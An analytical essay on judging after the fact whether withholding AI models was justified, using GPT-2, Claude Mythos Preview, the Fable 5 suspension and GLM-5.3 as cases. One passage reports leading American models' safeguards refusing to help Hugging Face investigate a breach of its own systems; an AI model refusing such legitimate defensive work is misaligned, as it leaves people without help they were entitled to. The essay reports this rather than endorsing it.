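# Judging after the fact whether withholding an AI model was justified

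## What withholding a model means and which decisions are under review

Withholding a model means deciding not to make a finished model, or one of its capabilities, generally available because of feared misuse, whether temporarily or permanently. AI companies usually release a model to the public soon after they finish it, but developers have withheld models or capabilities a few times since 2019. The term also covers the US government's June 2026 order that a company cut off foreign users from two models already in use. It is hard to tell afterwards whether such a decision was warranted or overcautious, because if the feared misuse never happens, withholding may have prevented it or there may have been nothing to prevent.

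The uncertainty has practical consequences, because people use each decision as an argument about the next. In November 2019 OpenAI released the full version of its text generator GPT-2, nine months after first declining to, and said it hoped the process would be a useful "test case" for developers of future powerful models. When Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, largely because of the model's skill at attacking software, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) compared the case to GPT-2 in *Claude Mythos*. Three months later, the biological risk researchers Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026) drew a lesson for biology from Mythos Preview in *The time window before biological AI spreads*.

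None of these comparisons rests on an agreed verdict about the earlier case. Mowshowitz calls GPT-2 harmless and, in the same sentence, calls the concern at the time "highly reasonable", so both critics and defenders of withholding can quote him. Trump and colleagues treat Anthropic's programme as proof that a company can delay a general release so that defenders can start work first. That doesn't establish whether Anthropic was right to do so, which a biologist would need to know before deciding whether to copy the arrangement.

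### Closed access and open weights

A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, plus a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Developers set the numbers by training. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text (OpenAI, *Better language models and their implications*, 2019). Anyone with a copy of the weights and powerful enough computers can run the model without the developer's permission.

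Under closed access, the weights stay on computers that the developer controls, and users send requests through a website or an API (an interface for other software). The developer can refuse some requests or close accounts, and it can quickly turn the model off. Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that it was removing access for every customer.

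With open weights, the developer publishes the numbers that make up the model, and anyone can download, run and alter them. The download page for *GLM-5.3*, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, shows 410,074 downloads in a month, along with three versions that users had trained further and 37 that they had compressed. If Z.ai deleted the page, those copies would remain. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modify or use the model once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. The hardware requirement, which Cornelißen (2026) puts at a minimum of 217 gigabytes in *GLM-5.3*, is some obstacle but will not stop a well-equipped group.

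So withholding a model for too long is easier to correct than publishing its weights too early, because a developer can release a withheld model at any time but cannot recall published weights. Releasing the model later does not recover the lost months, however. Closed release falls in between, because the developer can switch the model off to stop further use but cannot take back what an attacker has already obtained from it.

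### The forms of withholding

The simplest form of withholding is not releasing the model at all. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 weights, the training data and the training code, and published only a much smaller version of the model.

Restricted access means that only chosen users can use a model. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software infrastructure, under terms that limited its use to cybersecurity. According to Trump and colleagues, this programme, Project Glasswing, started with roughly 50 partners and later added about 150 more.

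A developer can also release a model with one capability blocked. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched on 9 June 2026, are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Trusted partners got Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, and the public got Fable 5. In Fable 5, smaller AI systems called classifiers check each exchange for signs of a cyberattack, and an older, weaker model handles any request they block. A simpler example from biology is AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its public web server does not allow predictions for certain viral proteins, according to *Protein Set Transformer*, a paper on a model of viral genomes.

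Leaving out training data is a borderline case of withholding. The makers of ESM3, a model that generates proteins, removed viral sequences from the training data of its open version. The makers of Evo 2, which models DNA, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus). *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) reports that both models did worse on virus-related tasks as a result. This is withholding in the sense that the public goes without a capability because developers feared its misuse. But there is no finished, unreleased model with the full capability for a later reviewer to test.

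Suspension by government order differs from all of these because the decision comes from outside the company and can come after release. The June 2026 order barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The resulting suspension was much wider than the written order, and anyone judging the order has to decide whether to assess the restriction as written or the suspension that followed.

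The

 term "staged release" needs care because its meaning has changed. OpenAI's February 2019 announcement of GPT-2 did not use the term and promised only to discuss the release strategy again in six months. In May, OpenAI began to describe a gradual release of a family of models, with time after each stage to assess the effects, which MIT Technology Review described as a revision of its stance. OpenAI made the weights permanently public at each stage, starting with a 124-million-parameter version in February, about 8% of the full size, followed by 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November.

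Most discussion of staged release today concerns models that people reach only through an API. For these models, the term "has no precise definition", according to the forum post *Staged release*. It can mean releasing a weaker version first, starting with a small number of users, or launching without certain functions, such as the ability to train the model further on one's own data. A commenter on the post adds that staged release at least implies not publishing weights immediately. That would have confused a reader in 2019, when staged release consisted entirely of publishing weights. The older sense, in which weaker versions are released first and the time before stronger ones is used to look for problems, is the better one to keep, because a reviewer can check it against dates and model sizes, and because giving access to a few chosen users already has its own name.

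### Five cases

| Case | Who decided | Stated fear | Form | Length of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | OpenAI | Deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale, including fake news, impersonation and spam | No release of the full model, then staged release | About nine months, to November 2019 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Anthropic | Attackers finding and exploiting unknown flaws in major software | Restricted access | Open-ended; Fable 5, a later model with safeguards, reached the public after nine weeks |
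| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) | US government | National security, without details; Anthropic understood it as a way round Fable 5's safeguards | Suspension by government order | 18 days, from 12 to 30 June; Fable 5 returned on 1 July |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Z.ai | Stronger ability than expected to find and exploit security flaws | Delayed open weights, restricted access meanwhile | 14 days, from 14 to 28 August |
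| ESM3 and Evo 2 (papers of 2025) | The models' developers | Help in designing dangerous viruses | Training data left out | No end date |

By August 2019, OpenAI was listing other groups that had withheld their larger text generators, including the software company Hugging Face. Mowshowitz nevertheless called Mythos Preview the first model apart from GPT-2 to be initially withheld from all public use.

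The lengths in the table depend on which start and end dates are used. Fable 5 opened to the public fifteen weeks after Anthropic's staff got an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and nine weeks after the announcement on 7 April. Fortune (2026) reports that the government's suspension lasted two weeks, but by Anthropic's dates it lasted 18 days, and Mythos 5 then returned only for a set of US organisations. For GLM-5.3, Cornelißen writes that Z.ai let its announced date slip, but the weights appeared exactly two weeks after the launch, which is the delay Axios had reported. It is also unclear how much Z.ai held back in those two weeks. Axios says that only selected security partners could use the model, while eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* says that Z.ai reserved only the sensitive exploit features for vetted partners.

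A larger difference between the cases is how much the decision-makers put in writing. In 2019, OpenAI listed its fears, called the decision an experiment and admitted that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". Anthropic published over two hundred pages of tests and assessments in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, but it states in a footnote that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic made a judgement call, so a reviewer cannot assess the decision just by checking whether the model crossed a threshold in that policy.

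The government gave the least public explanation for its decision. According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote of two weeks' work to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. Most of the public detail about the concern behind the order therefore comes from Anthropic, which objected to the order.

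Z.ai explained briefly that cyber capability had "developed faster than we expected" as the company extended the later phase of training. The explanation may matter as a precedent. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the AI governance organisation Concordia AI, told Reuters that, to the best of his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying open weights before.

### Four questions for every case

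Cases this different are hard to compare directly, but a reviewer can ask the same four questions of each.

One question is whether the capability was real. A developer's alarm is a prediction about what people could do with the model, and it can be wrong in either direction. The answer also depends on naming the capability narrowly, because "good at hacking" covers skills that carry different dangers. On Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 slightly beats Fable 5 on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities (flaws in software that an attacker could use), by 84.5 to 83.8. On ExploitBench, which tests the writing of exploits (working code that uses such a flaw), it trails by 54.4 to 78.0.

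Lead time is the time between a withheld model being ready and a comparable one becoming available without restriction. It limits what a delay can achieve, because withholding a model prevents very little once anyone can get the same help elsewhere. In February 2019, OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could already reproduce its results. It claimed only that its strategy would limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field more time for discussion.

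One question is whether anyone used the time gained by withholding the model. Trump and colleagues write that a pause "matters only if it can be used to fix problems during it". For software, that means finding and patching flaws before attackers have the same tool. For biology, it could mean updating the screening that DNA suppliers apply to their orders, which may take far longer than a patch. If two developers each hold a model back for two months, their decisions look identical on the day of the announcement, even if only one developer's partners go on to repair software in that time.

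When a model is withheld, people lose the chance to use it for defence, research or ordinary work. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people when the order arrived. Blocking a model's capabilities can also do harm. Axios reports that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, the open predecessor of GLM-5.3, to investigate a breach of its own systems after the safeguards on leading American models had stopped them from helping. A two-week delay may do so little harm that even a small benefit would justify it, whereas a nine-month delay, or an exclusion with no end date, would need a much larger one.

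## What it means for a decision to withhold to be justified

Someone who calls a decision to withhold a model justified may mean any of four things:

- The developer followed a sound process. It tested the model, consulted people with the right expertise, considered alternatives such as restricted access and wrote down its reasons.
- The evidence available at the time supported what the developer believed about the danger and about the lead time.
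- On that evidence, the expected benefits of withholding exceeded the expected costs.
- The decision turned out well, because withholding prevented more harm than it caused.

Mowshowitz's two remarks about GPT-2 are compatible because they apply different standards. He was judging the outcome when he called the model harmless, and the evidence when he called the concern "highly reasonable". Neither remark settles whether the benefits of a nine-month delay outweighed its drawbacks.

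A single decision can meet some of these standards and fail others. Suppose outside experts test a new model and find it can write working exploits. The company's managers discuss the alternatives, record their reasons and withhold the model for six months. They also know that a rival plans to publish an equally capable model within days, so they can expect withholding theirs to prevent almost no harm. The rival's launch is then unexpectedly delayed by a year, and software firms use the time to repair a serious flaw. The process was careful, the evidence of danger was good and the outcome was excellent, but given what the managers knew when they decided, the expected benefits of withholding the model did not outweigh the drawbacks.

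The expected-value standard is the best guide to whether a decision was right, as long as the reviewer applies it to the evidence available at the time. A sound process makes a good decision more likely and leaves documents to check, but careful people can still choose badly. The outcome depends partly on luck. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, quote the psychologist Ward Edwards, who wrote that "A decision is therefore a bet" and that one should judge it by the stakes and the odds.

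| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Good decision | Tests show a real danger, and software firms repair the flaws before a comparable model appears | Tests show a real danger, but a rival unexpectedly publishes a comparable model a week later, so the delay costs users something and protects nobody |
| Bad decision | Managers withhold an untested model on a hunch, and it happens to be dangerous | Managers withhold an untested model on a hunch, and it happens to be harmless |

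A critic who knows only that a delay achieved nothing can't tell which row the decision belongs in.

### The expected-value test

Withholding passes the expected-value test if

(reduction in the chance of serious misuse) × (size of the loss) > benefits forgone

The benefits forgone include whatever users would have gained from the model during the delay, including its use in defence.

Suppose a developer thinks that releasing a model now carries a 1% chance of an attack costing $20 billion, and that a six-month delay would cut the chance to 0.4%. The cut of 0.6 percentage points is worth $120 million. If the delay costs $80 million in forgone benefits, the developer should withhold the model.

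Now suppose that rivals will match the model in six weeks. Attackers can then use a rival's model for most of the delay, and the cut shrinks to 0.1 points. That is worth $20 million, less than the $80 million the delay costs, so the delay fails the test. A shorter delay might still pass. If the $80 million accrues evenly over 26 weeks, a six-week delay costs about $18 million, slightly less than the $20 million it is worth. So a reviewer has to judge the length of a delay as well as the decision to delay.

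The verdict depends on what the developer could have known about its rivals. If nobody outside the rival company could have foreseen the launch, the six-month delay was still a good decision when the developer made it. If the rival had announced the date, the developer should have used the smaller figure.

These numbers are all hard to obtain. A developer has no long record of similar releases from which to calculate a 1% chance, and estimates of the loss can easily differ tenfold. The original delay is worth $30 million if the loss is $5 billion, and $300 million if it is $50 billion. Working out the break-even point is often more informative. If the loss is $20 billion and the delay costs $80 million, the delay has to cut the chance of misuse by at least 0.4 percentage points. People who can't agree on the exact reduction may still agree on whether it is that large.

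### Hindsight and outcome bias

Reviewers who know what happened find it hard to reconstruct how likely each outcome looked beforehand. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, first published in 1975), Fischhoff gave students short descriptions of obscure events, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, each with four possible outcomes. One group estimated the probability of each outcome without knowing what had happened. Four other groups were each told that a different outcome was the true one, and then made the same estimates.

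In one sample, students who knew no outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% chance, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. In all 24 comparisons across the experiment, reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability, by 10.8 points on average. The reported outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed that the British had won gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after early defeats. A reviewer reading a developer's old test results could easily give more weight to whichever warning or reassurance later events seemed to confirm.

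Telling people to ignore the outcome hardly helped. When Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as if they did not know what had happened, their answers still shifted by an average of 9.2 points. When 94 others tried to guess the answers of students who did not know, the average shift was 8.7 points. The second task is close to that of a reviewer, who has to work out how a danger looked to somebody else.

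Attempts to repeat the study have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists one success and two failures. In the successful replication, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 890 people in the experiment on ignoring a known outcome and found a shift of 0.60 standard deviations. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that later studies found the bias in a wide variety of experimental and real-world settings. I think the bias is real, though its size in any one review is hard to predict.

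Even a modest hindsight bias can change a close verdict. Fischhoff calculated that learning an outcome multiplied its apparent odds by about two on average, with a range of 1.2 to 3.5. In the earlier example, the model had a 1% chance of misuse. Suppose a rival later publishes a comparable model and nothing bad happens. A reviewer who doubles the odds of a harmless release will put the original danger at about 0.5%. If the delay still removes three-fifths of the danger, it seems worth $60 million, which is less than its cost. If the reviewer multiplies the odds by only 1.2, the delay seems worth about $100 million, which is still more than its cost. The smaller factor is probably more realistic here, because the effect was weaker for outcomes that people already thought likely.

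Outcome bias is a separate error, which can occur even when the reviewer knows the exact odds. In their first experiment, Baron and Hershey asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose an operation that would relieve a man's chest pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but killed 8% of patients. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Seven of the eight students questioned afterwards said that outcomes should not count, but those seven also showed the bias.

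Twenty students is a small sample, but the result has held up well. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. Participants rated successful decisions 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher than unsuccessful ones. Among those who said outcomes should not matter, the difference was still 0.64.

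Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments is closer to withholding, because it tested how people judge someone who declines a risk. A man takes a guaranteed $200 instead of an 80% chance of $300, and then learns how the gamble would have ended. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. By the same logic, a developer that withholds a model will look less wise if a rival's release goes well than if it goes badly, whatever the evidence was at the time.

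Outcomes can still be legitimate evidence. Baron and Hershey point out that when a reviewer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad outcome is some reason to suspect that there were warning signs. This applies to reviews of AI developers' decisions, because developers keep many of their test results private. Outcomes can also improve estimates for later decisions of the same kind. But the more complete the record of a decision, the less a reviewer needs the outcome to judge it.

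*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* reports that warning reviewers about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct past perspectives might. A reviewer should therefore first establish what the developer knew on the day of the decision and write down a judgement on that basis, before looking at what happened next. Reviewers should judge decisions that turned out well in the same way, though Baron and Hershey observe that people rarely set up inquiries into them.

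### The argument from irreversibility

Defenders of withholding often argue that a developer can end a delay but can't recall open weights. The economic version of this argument goes back to Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates it with a piece of land that someone can preserve or develop in each of two periods. Development is permanent, and its value becomes clear only at the start of the second period. Someone who develops the land at once has no choice left by then, while someone who waited can pick whichever use has proved better. The gain from being able to choose later is the option value:

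option value = E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

Here E is the average over the possible futures, and "develop" and "preserve" stand for the second-period value of each use. The option value is never negative, because choosing after learning the facts is at least as good as committing to the use that looks better on average. This value does not depend on a dislike of risk.

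Suppose publishing a model's weights would bring $100 million in benefits if they are safe and a net loss of $400 million if they are dangerous, and there is a 10% chance that they are dangerous. Publishing now has an expected value of $50 million. Waiting two months reduces the benefits of safe weights to $85 million, but tests during those months will reveal whether the weights are dangerous. The developer then publishes only safe weights, for an expected value of $76.5 million, so waiting is better. If the tests reveal nothing and the developer publishes anyway, the expected value of waiting falls to $36.5 million, and publishing at once would have been better.

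So irreversibility alone isn't enough to support the argument. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* lists three conditions: uncertainty, irreversibility, and learning from waiting. It concludes that delay has no benefit if it can't resolve the uncertainty.

Releasing open weights is clearly irreversible. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which fits closed models well. The argument for withholding a model to preserve option value is weaker for closed models because the developer can still withdraw them.

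Whether people learn anything from a delay depends on what they do during it. They learn little about a model by leaving it on a server. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how firms adopt AI, distinguishes waiting from running a limited pilot, which costs something but produces knowledge and leaves the larger decision open. Restricted access can do the same for a developer. If the chosen users repair software, it can also reduce the danger directly, which can make a delay worthwhile even when nobody learns anything new about the model.

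Economists also disagree about how far the theorem extends. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) explain in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that the early work covered all-or-nothing choices and simple linear benefits. Later economists argued that the result often fails for choices of degree, and Narain and colleagues reply that the exceptions are special cases. This dispute matters little for publishing weights, which is close to an all-or-nothing choice, but it matters more for decisions about how many users to admit or which functions to allow.

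A more serious objection is that delay also does lasting harm. A patient who would have benefited from a discovery this year may not be alive next year, and a company that couldn't use a model to find a flaw may suffer a breach that a later release can't undo. Sims and Finnoff (2014) describe a similar conflict in *Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy*: permanent environmental damage favours caution, while the unrecoverable cost of protective measures favours delaying them. Since releasing and withholding a model can both cause irreversible losses, the developer has to compare the sizes of those losses and can't justify withholding just by pointing out that weights can't be recalled.

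How much repeated delays strengthen this objection depends on whether each delay also holds up the next model. If a developer holds back each of four successive models for three months while work on the next continues, users are always three months behind. If each delay also holds up the next model, because the developer needs revenue or feedback from users, users end up a year behind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small increases in marginal risk can also add up to a substantial increase overall. A reviewer who counts the cumulative harm of many delays should therefore count the cumulative danger of many releases too.

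### Withholding when danger cannot be ruled out

Some developers follow a simpler rule of taking precautions unless they can rule out the danger. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards against misuse and theft of the model's weights. The company had not determined that the model needed them, but it "could not rule out the need" because the model had done better on tests than its predecessor. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that the model had not crossed the relevant threshold.

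The rule is attractive because it lets people act without first proving danger. The objection is that no evidence could satisfy it. If 300 independent attempts to misuse a model all fail, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that such attempts succeed less than about 1% of the time. More failed attempts would lower that limit but never to zero, and someone can always think of a method the testers didn't try.

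Anthropic's later experience supports part of this objection. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its preset capability levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected, and that the science of evaluation could not provide "dispositive answers". It had taken precautions in such cases, but admitted that its own uncertainty made a weak case for asking other companies to act. The same month, Anthropic (2026) still judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for AI research ability, but noted that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective.

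Taken literally, the rule also applies regardless of how large the danger is or how much the precaution costs. A one-in-a-million chance of a $20 billion loss has an expected cost of $20,000, which can't justify an $80 million delay. No one can rule out that withholding will itself do serious harm, for instance by denying defenders a tool they need, so the rule would forbid both releasing the model and withholding it.

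It works better as a temporary default when precautions impose little burden. Anthropic's use of it in 2025 is easier to defend than a decision to withhold would have been, because customers still got the model. A developer that withholds a model should say how small a chance of harm it would accept, what evidence would show that the chance is that small, and when it will review the decision. A reviewer can ask which test result would have led the developer to release the model. If none would have, the tests played no part in the decision.

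### Publicity as a motive

Calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises how capable it is, and critics have accused developers of hype over both GPT-2 and Mythos Preview. Wanting publicity does not by itself make withholding unjustified. If the delay in the worked example is worth $120 million and costs $80 million, it is worth having even if the managers mainly wanted headlines. Likewise, good intentions do not justify a delay that costs more than the harm it prevents.

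The developer's motive does affect how far a reviewer should trust its figures. In the example, the developer claims that the delay cuts the chance of misuse by 0.6 points, against a break-even point of 0.4, so exaggerating the reduction by half could make a failing decision appear to pass. A reviewer who suspects a publicity motive should therefore give less weight to the developer's own account and more to tests that outsiders can repeat. Baron and Hershey note that outcomes also become more useful evidence when decision-makers have reason to deceive their evaluators about what they knew.

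Commercial motives can also lead a developer to understate a model's danger, because it loses sales while it withholds the model. A reviewer should be as wary of that as of a developer that exaggerates the danger for publicity.

A motive can still count against the decision if it changed how the developer made that decision. Managers who ignored reassuring test results, or rejected restricted access because withholding the model entirely would attract more attention, did not follow a sound process. Evidence of this would be in the decision record, for example a draft announcement written before the tests were finished.

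## What later misuse, or its absence, can show

A reviewer shouldn't judge a decision by its outcome alone, but still needs later events to find out whether the model was dangerous and whether withholding it prevented anything. The reviewer has to estimate counterfactual misuse, which is the misuse that would have happened if the developer had released the model. Nobody can observe that directly, so the evidence has to come from tests, leaks and what people did with similar models.

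### Marginal risk

Even an exact figure for how much people would have misused a withheld model could overstate what withholding it achieved. Suppose criminals would have used the model to make 1,000 scam calls, but they make 900 of those calls anyway with a rival's product. Withholding the model prevented only the other 100, which are the marginal risk of releasing it, meaning the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other available tools.

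Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, divide the assessment of marginal risk into six steps. They wrote about open weights, but the steps work for other releases too. One of their examples is the use of AI to find vulnerabilities in software:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how. Here, individual hackers, small groups or states would search software for flaws.
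2. Describe the risk that exists without the model. Attackers already had automated tools for finding flaws.
3. Describe the existing defences. Defenders can run the same tools first, and some companies pay outsiders to report flaws.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated the search with open models.
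5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to any added risk. They could use the same models to test their own software and watch for attacks.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. This assessment assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them.

A February 2024 paper concluded that the marginal risk was low, but it concluded the opposite for fake sexual images of real people. People had already made vast numbers of these images with open models, which took little skill to use and could run on a phone, and defences looked hard to build.

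The low rating for software depended on the assumption, in the last step, that defenders have the advantage. Two years later, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start, which suggests that it no longer took that advantage for granted. An assessment of marginal risk therefore needs a date, and a reviewer can't apply one from 2024 to a model from 2026.

Kapoor and colleagues also applied their steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and judged six of them incomplete. Those six may be right about the danger, but none is enough on its own to show that open models increased it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools.

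Critics of marginal risk object mainly that the baseline keeps moving, so small increases in risk can add up unnoticed. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) therefore asks companies or regulators to set a tolerable level of risk first. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to justify each open release by comparing it with the one before. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), organisations also lack a shared baseline, so two companies could report different marginal risks for very similar models.

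These objections matter more to someone deciding whether to release a model than to someone reviewing a past delay. Withholding one model doesn't remove the others, so to learn what the delay prevented, a reviewer has to compare the model with whatever else was available, even if the total risk was already too high. The comparison also has to cover the period after release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that users can later retrain an open model and weaken its protections, so a model that adds little risk in its first week may add more after a year.

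### Why quiet proves so little

Suppose a reviewer starts with a 50% probability that a withheld model is dangerous, meaning that its release would lead to serious misuse. The developer keeps the model on its own computers, and nobody reports any misuse. If the model is dangerous, the chance of such quiet is still about 98%, because attackers can't reach the model unless someone steals or leaks it. If the model is harmless, the chance is about 99%, since people occasionally blame a model for something it had no part in. By Bayes' rule, the new probability that the model is dangerous is

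(0.98 × 0.5) / (0.98 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.5) ≈ 0.497

The reviewer has learned almost nothing, so the quiet supports neither the critics of withholding nor its defenders.

Suppose another developer makes an equivalent model freely available. The chance of six months passing without serious misuse might be 40% if the model is dangerous and 90% if it is harmless. If the reviewer again starts from a 50% probability of danger, six months without serious misuse lowers it to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.9), or about 31%. Serious misuse during that time would instead raise it to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%. Either outcome is evidence about the danger because attackers had the chance to act.

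People can reasonably disagree about the 40%. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin answered a critic who had pointed to the lack of visible disasters after the announcement of Mythos Preview. Wiblin suggested that safeguards might be working, that most breaches might be stealthy, that attackers might be slow to change their habits, or that Mythos Preview might be far ahead of every other model. The first three could still explain a lack of visible disasters once an equivalent model is available. If they raise the chance that a dangerous model produces six quiet months to 70%, observing six quiet months lowers the probability that the model is dangerous only to 44%.

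Six months is also too short to test for rare disasters. In the earlier worked example, releasing a model carried a 1% chance of a $20 billion attack. If that estimate is correct, there is still a 99% chance of no attack, compared with 100% if the model is harmless. A reviewer who was 50% confident in the estimate would still be 49.7% confident after seeing no attack, even though everyone had access to the model. A quiet period is therefore much better evidence about common crimes such as scams than about catastrophes.

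### The year 2000 repairs

Repairs can also make a real danger look imaginary. Many older computer programs stored years as two digits and would have confused 2000 with 1900. Governments and companies spent heavily on fixing them, and the Commerce Department estimated the total for the United States at about $100 billion. There were few serious failures when 2000 arrived. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked, while others concluded that the danger had been exaggerated.

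The sceptics' best evidence was that countries such as Italy and Russia had spent far less and also had little trouble. Defenders of the repairs replied that some of these countries depended less on computers, and that they benefited from software that international suppliers had already fixed. The fault did cause harm in Sheffield, England, where a hospital computer miscalculated pregnant women's ages after the date change, and more than 150 women received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome.

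The fault was real, but some of the spending may still have been unnecessary. Comparing countries gives better evidence of this than the calm new year does, because some countries had done much less repair work. The same ambiguity arises when a developer gives a withheld model to software firms and they repair flaws before an equivalent model appears. If no attacks follow, that could mean that the repairs worked or that attackers would never have used the flaws.

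### Ranking the evidence

Better evidence comes from cases where people had the capability, or something close to it. The kinds of evidence below are ranked by how closely those cases resemble the release that never happened.

| Evidence | Why it ranks here | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Misuse of a leaked copy | Real attackers have the same model | Undetected misuse makes the model look too safe, and a leak may reach fewer people than a release |
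| 2. Misuse of an equivalent released by others | Real attackers have a similar model | The "equivalent" may differ in skill, price or safeguards |
| 3. Misuse of weaker versions | Real attackers have a less capable relative of the model | It understates the danger if the harmful skill appears only in the full version |
| 4. Controlled uplift trials | Researchers compare people working with and without the model | Volunteers doing set tasks may perform better or worse than real attackers |
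| 5. Attempts blocked by safeguards | People tried to misuse a model, but might have failed anyway | The developer usually writes the report and decides what counts as an attempt |

Uplift trials are the most rigorous way to isolate a model's effect, because researchers can assign participants at random. They rank fourth because they measure only what people can do, while real misuse also requires a motive, money and a willingness to risk prison. Where waiting to observe the harm is not an option, as in biology, trials may be the best evidence available. Staged release, which OpenAI used for GPT-2, is designed to produce evidence about weaker versions of a model.

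Undetected misuse affects the top three rows, and even known misuse is hard to trace to a particular model. In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) studied 212 malicious services and projects built on language models between February and September 2023. They often identified the underlying model by reading code or monitoring network traffic. For three commercial services, they also trained a classifier to identify which model had written the responses, with precision and recall of 0.87. Few scam victims could use methods like these to identify the model involved.

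Counting the available tools is easier than measuring misuse, but it can make misuse look larger than it is. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 "uncensored" models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. One of them, with over 19 million downloads, was a general-purpose model that its makers had published without content filtering, and many of those downloads were presumably for ordinary work. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) examined 1,643 applications that use models without safeguards and classified 25% as explicitly malicious. That figure is closer to a measure of misuse, but it doesn't show how many people the applications harmed or what their users would have done without them.

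Reports of blocked attempts have a different weakness, which is that the developer has to guess what users intend. Searching software for vulnerabilities, for example, is often legitimate, as Kapoor and colleagues note. A developer can count every suspicious request to defend its caution, or only the most blatant ones to reassure customers. In March 2023 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, asked companies that host models to release audits of how people use and abuse them. Outsiders could check a developer's count only if such an audit included samples of the requests and the rules for classifying them.

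### Estimating how much misuse a release added

A list of incidents can't show how many of them would have happened anyway, so researchers need a comparison. Since nobody released the withheld model, they will usually have to study the release of an equivalent model.

The simplest design is a before-and-after series, which tracks misuse for months on either side of the release. It assumes that, without the release, misuse would have continued on its earlier trend, and that people recorded it the same way throughout. Fraud statistics don't meet the second condition. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center first tracked complaints mentioning AI in its figures for 2025, according to the trade publication PPC Land, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. Total reported losses rose by 26% that year, but they include much fraud unrelated to AI.

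Researchers can estimate a release's effect more accurately by comparing affected and unaffected targets. Suppose that after the release, monthly attacks rise from 100 to 160 on software that the model can break, and from 100 to 130 on software that it can't. The before-and-after estimate is 60 extra attacks a month. If both kinds of software would otherwise have followed the same trend, the better estimate is 30.

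That estimate also assumes that attackers don't switch targets. If 10 of the monthly attacks moved from the unaffected software to the affected software, attacks on the unaffected software would otherwise have reached 140, and the general trend would be a rise of 40. The affected software's rise of 60 would then consist of those 40, the 10 attacks that moved and 10 new ones, so the switching would have tripled the estimate of new attacks from 10 to 30.

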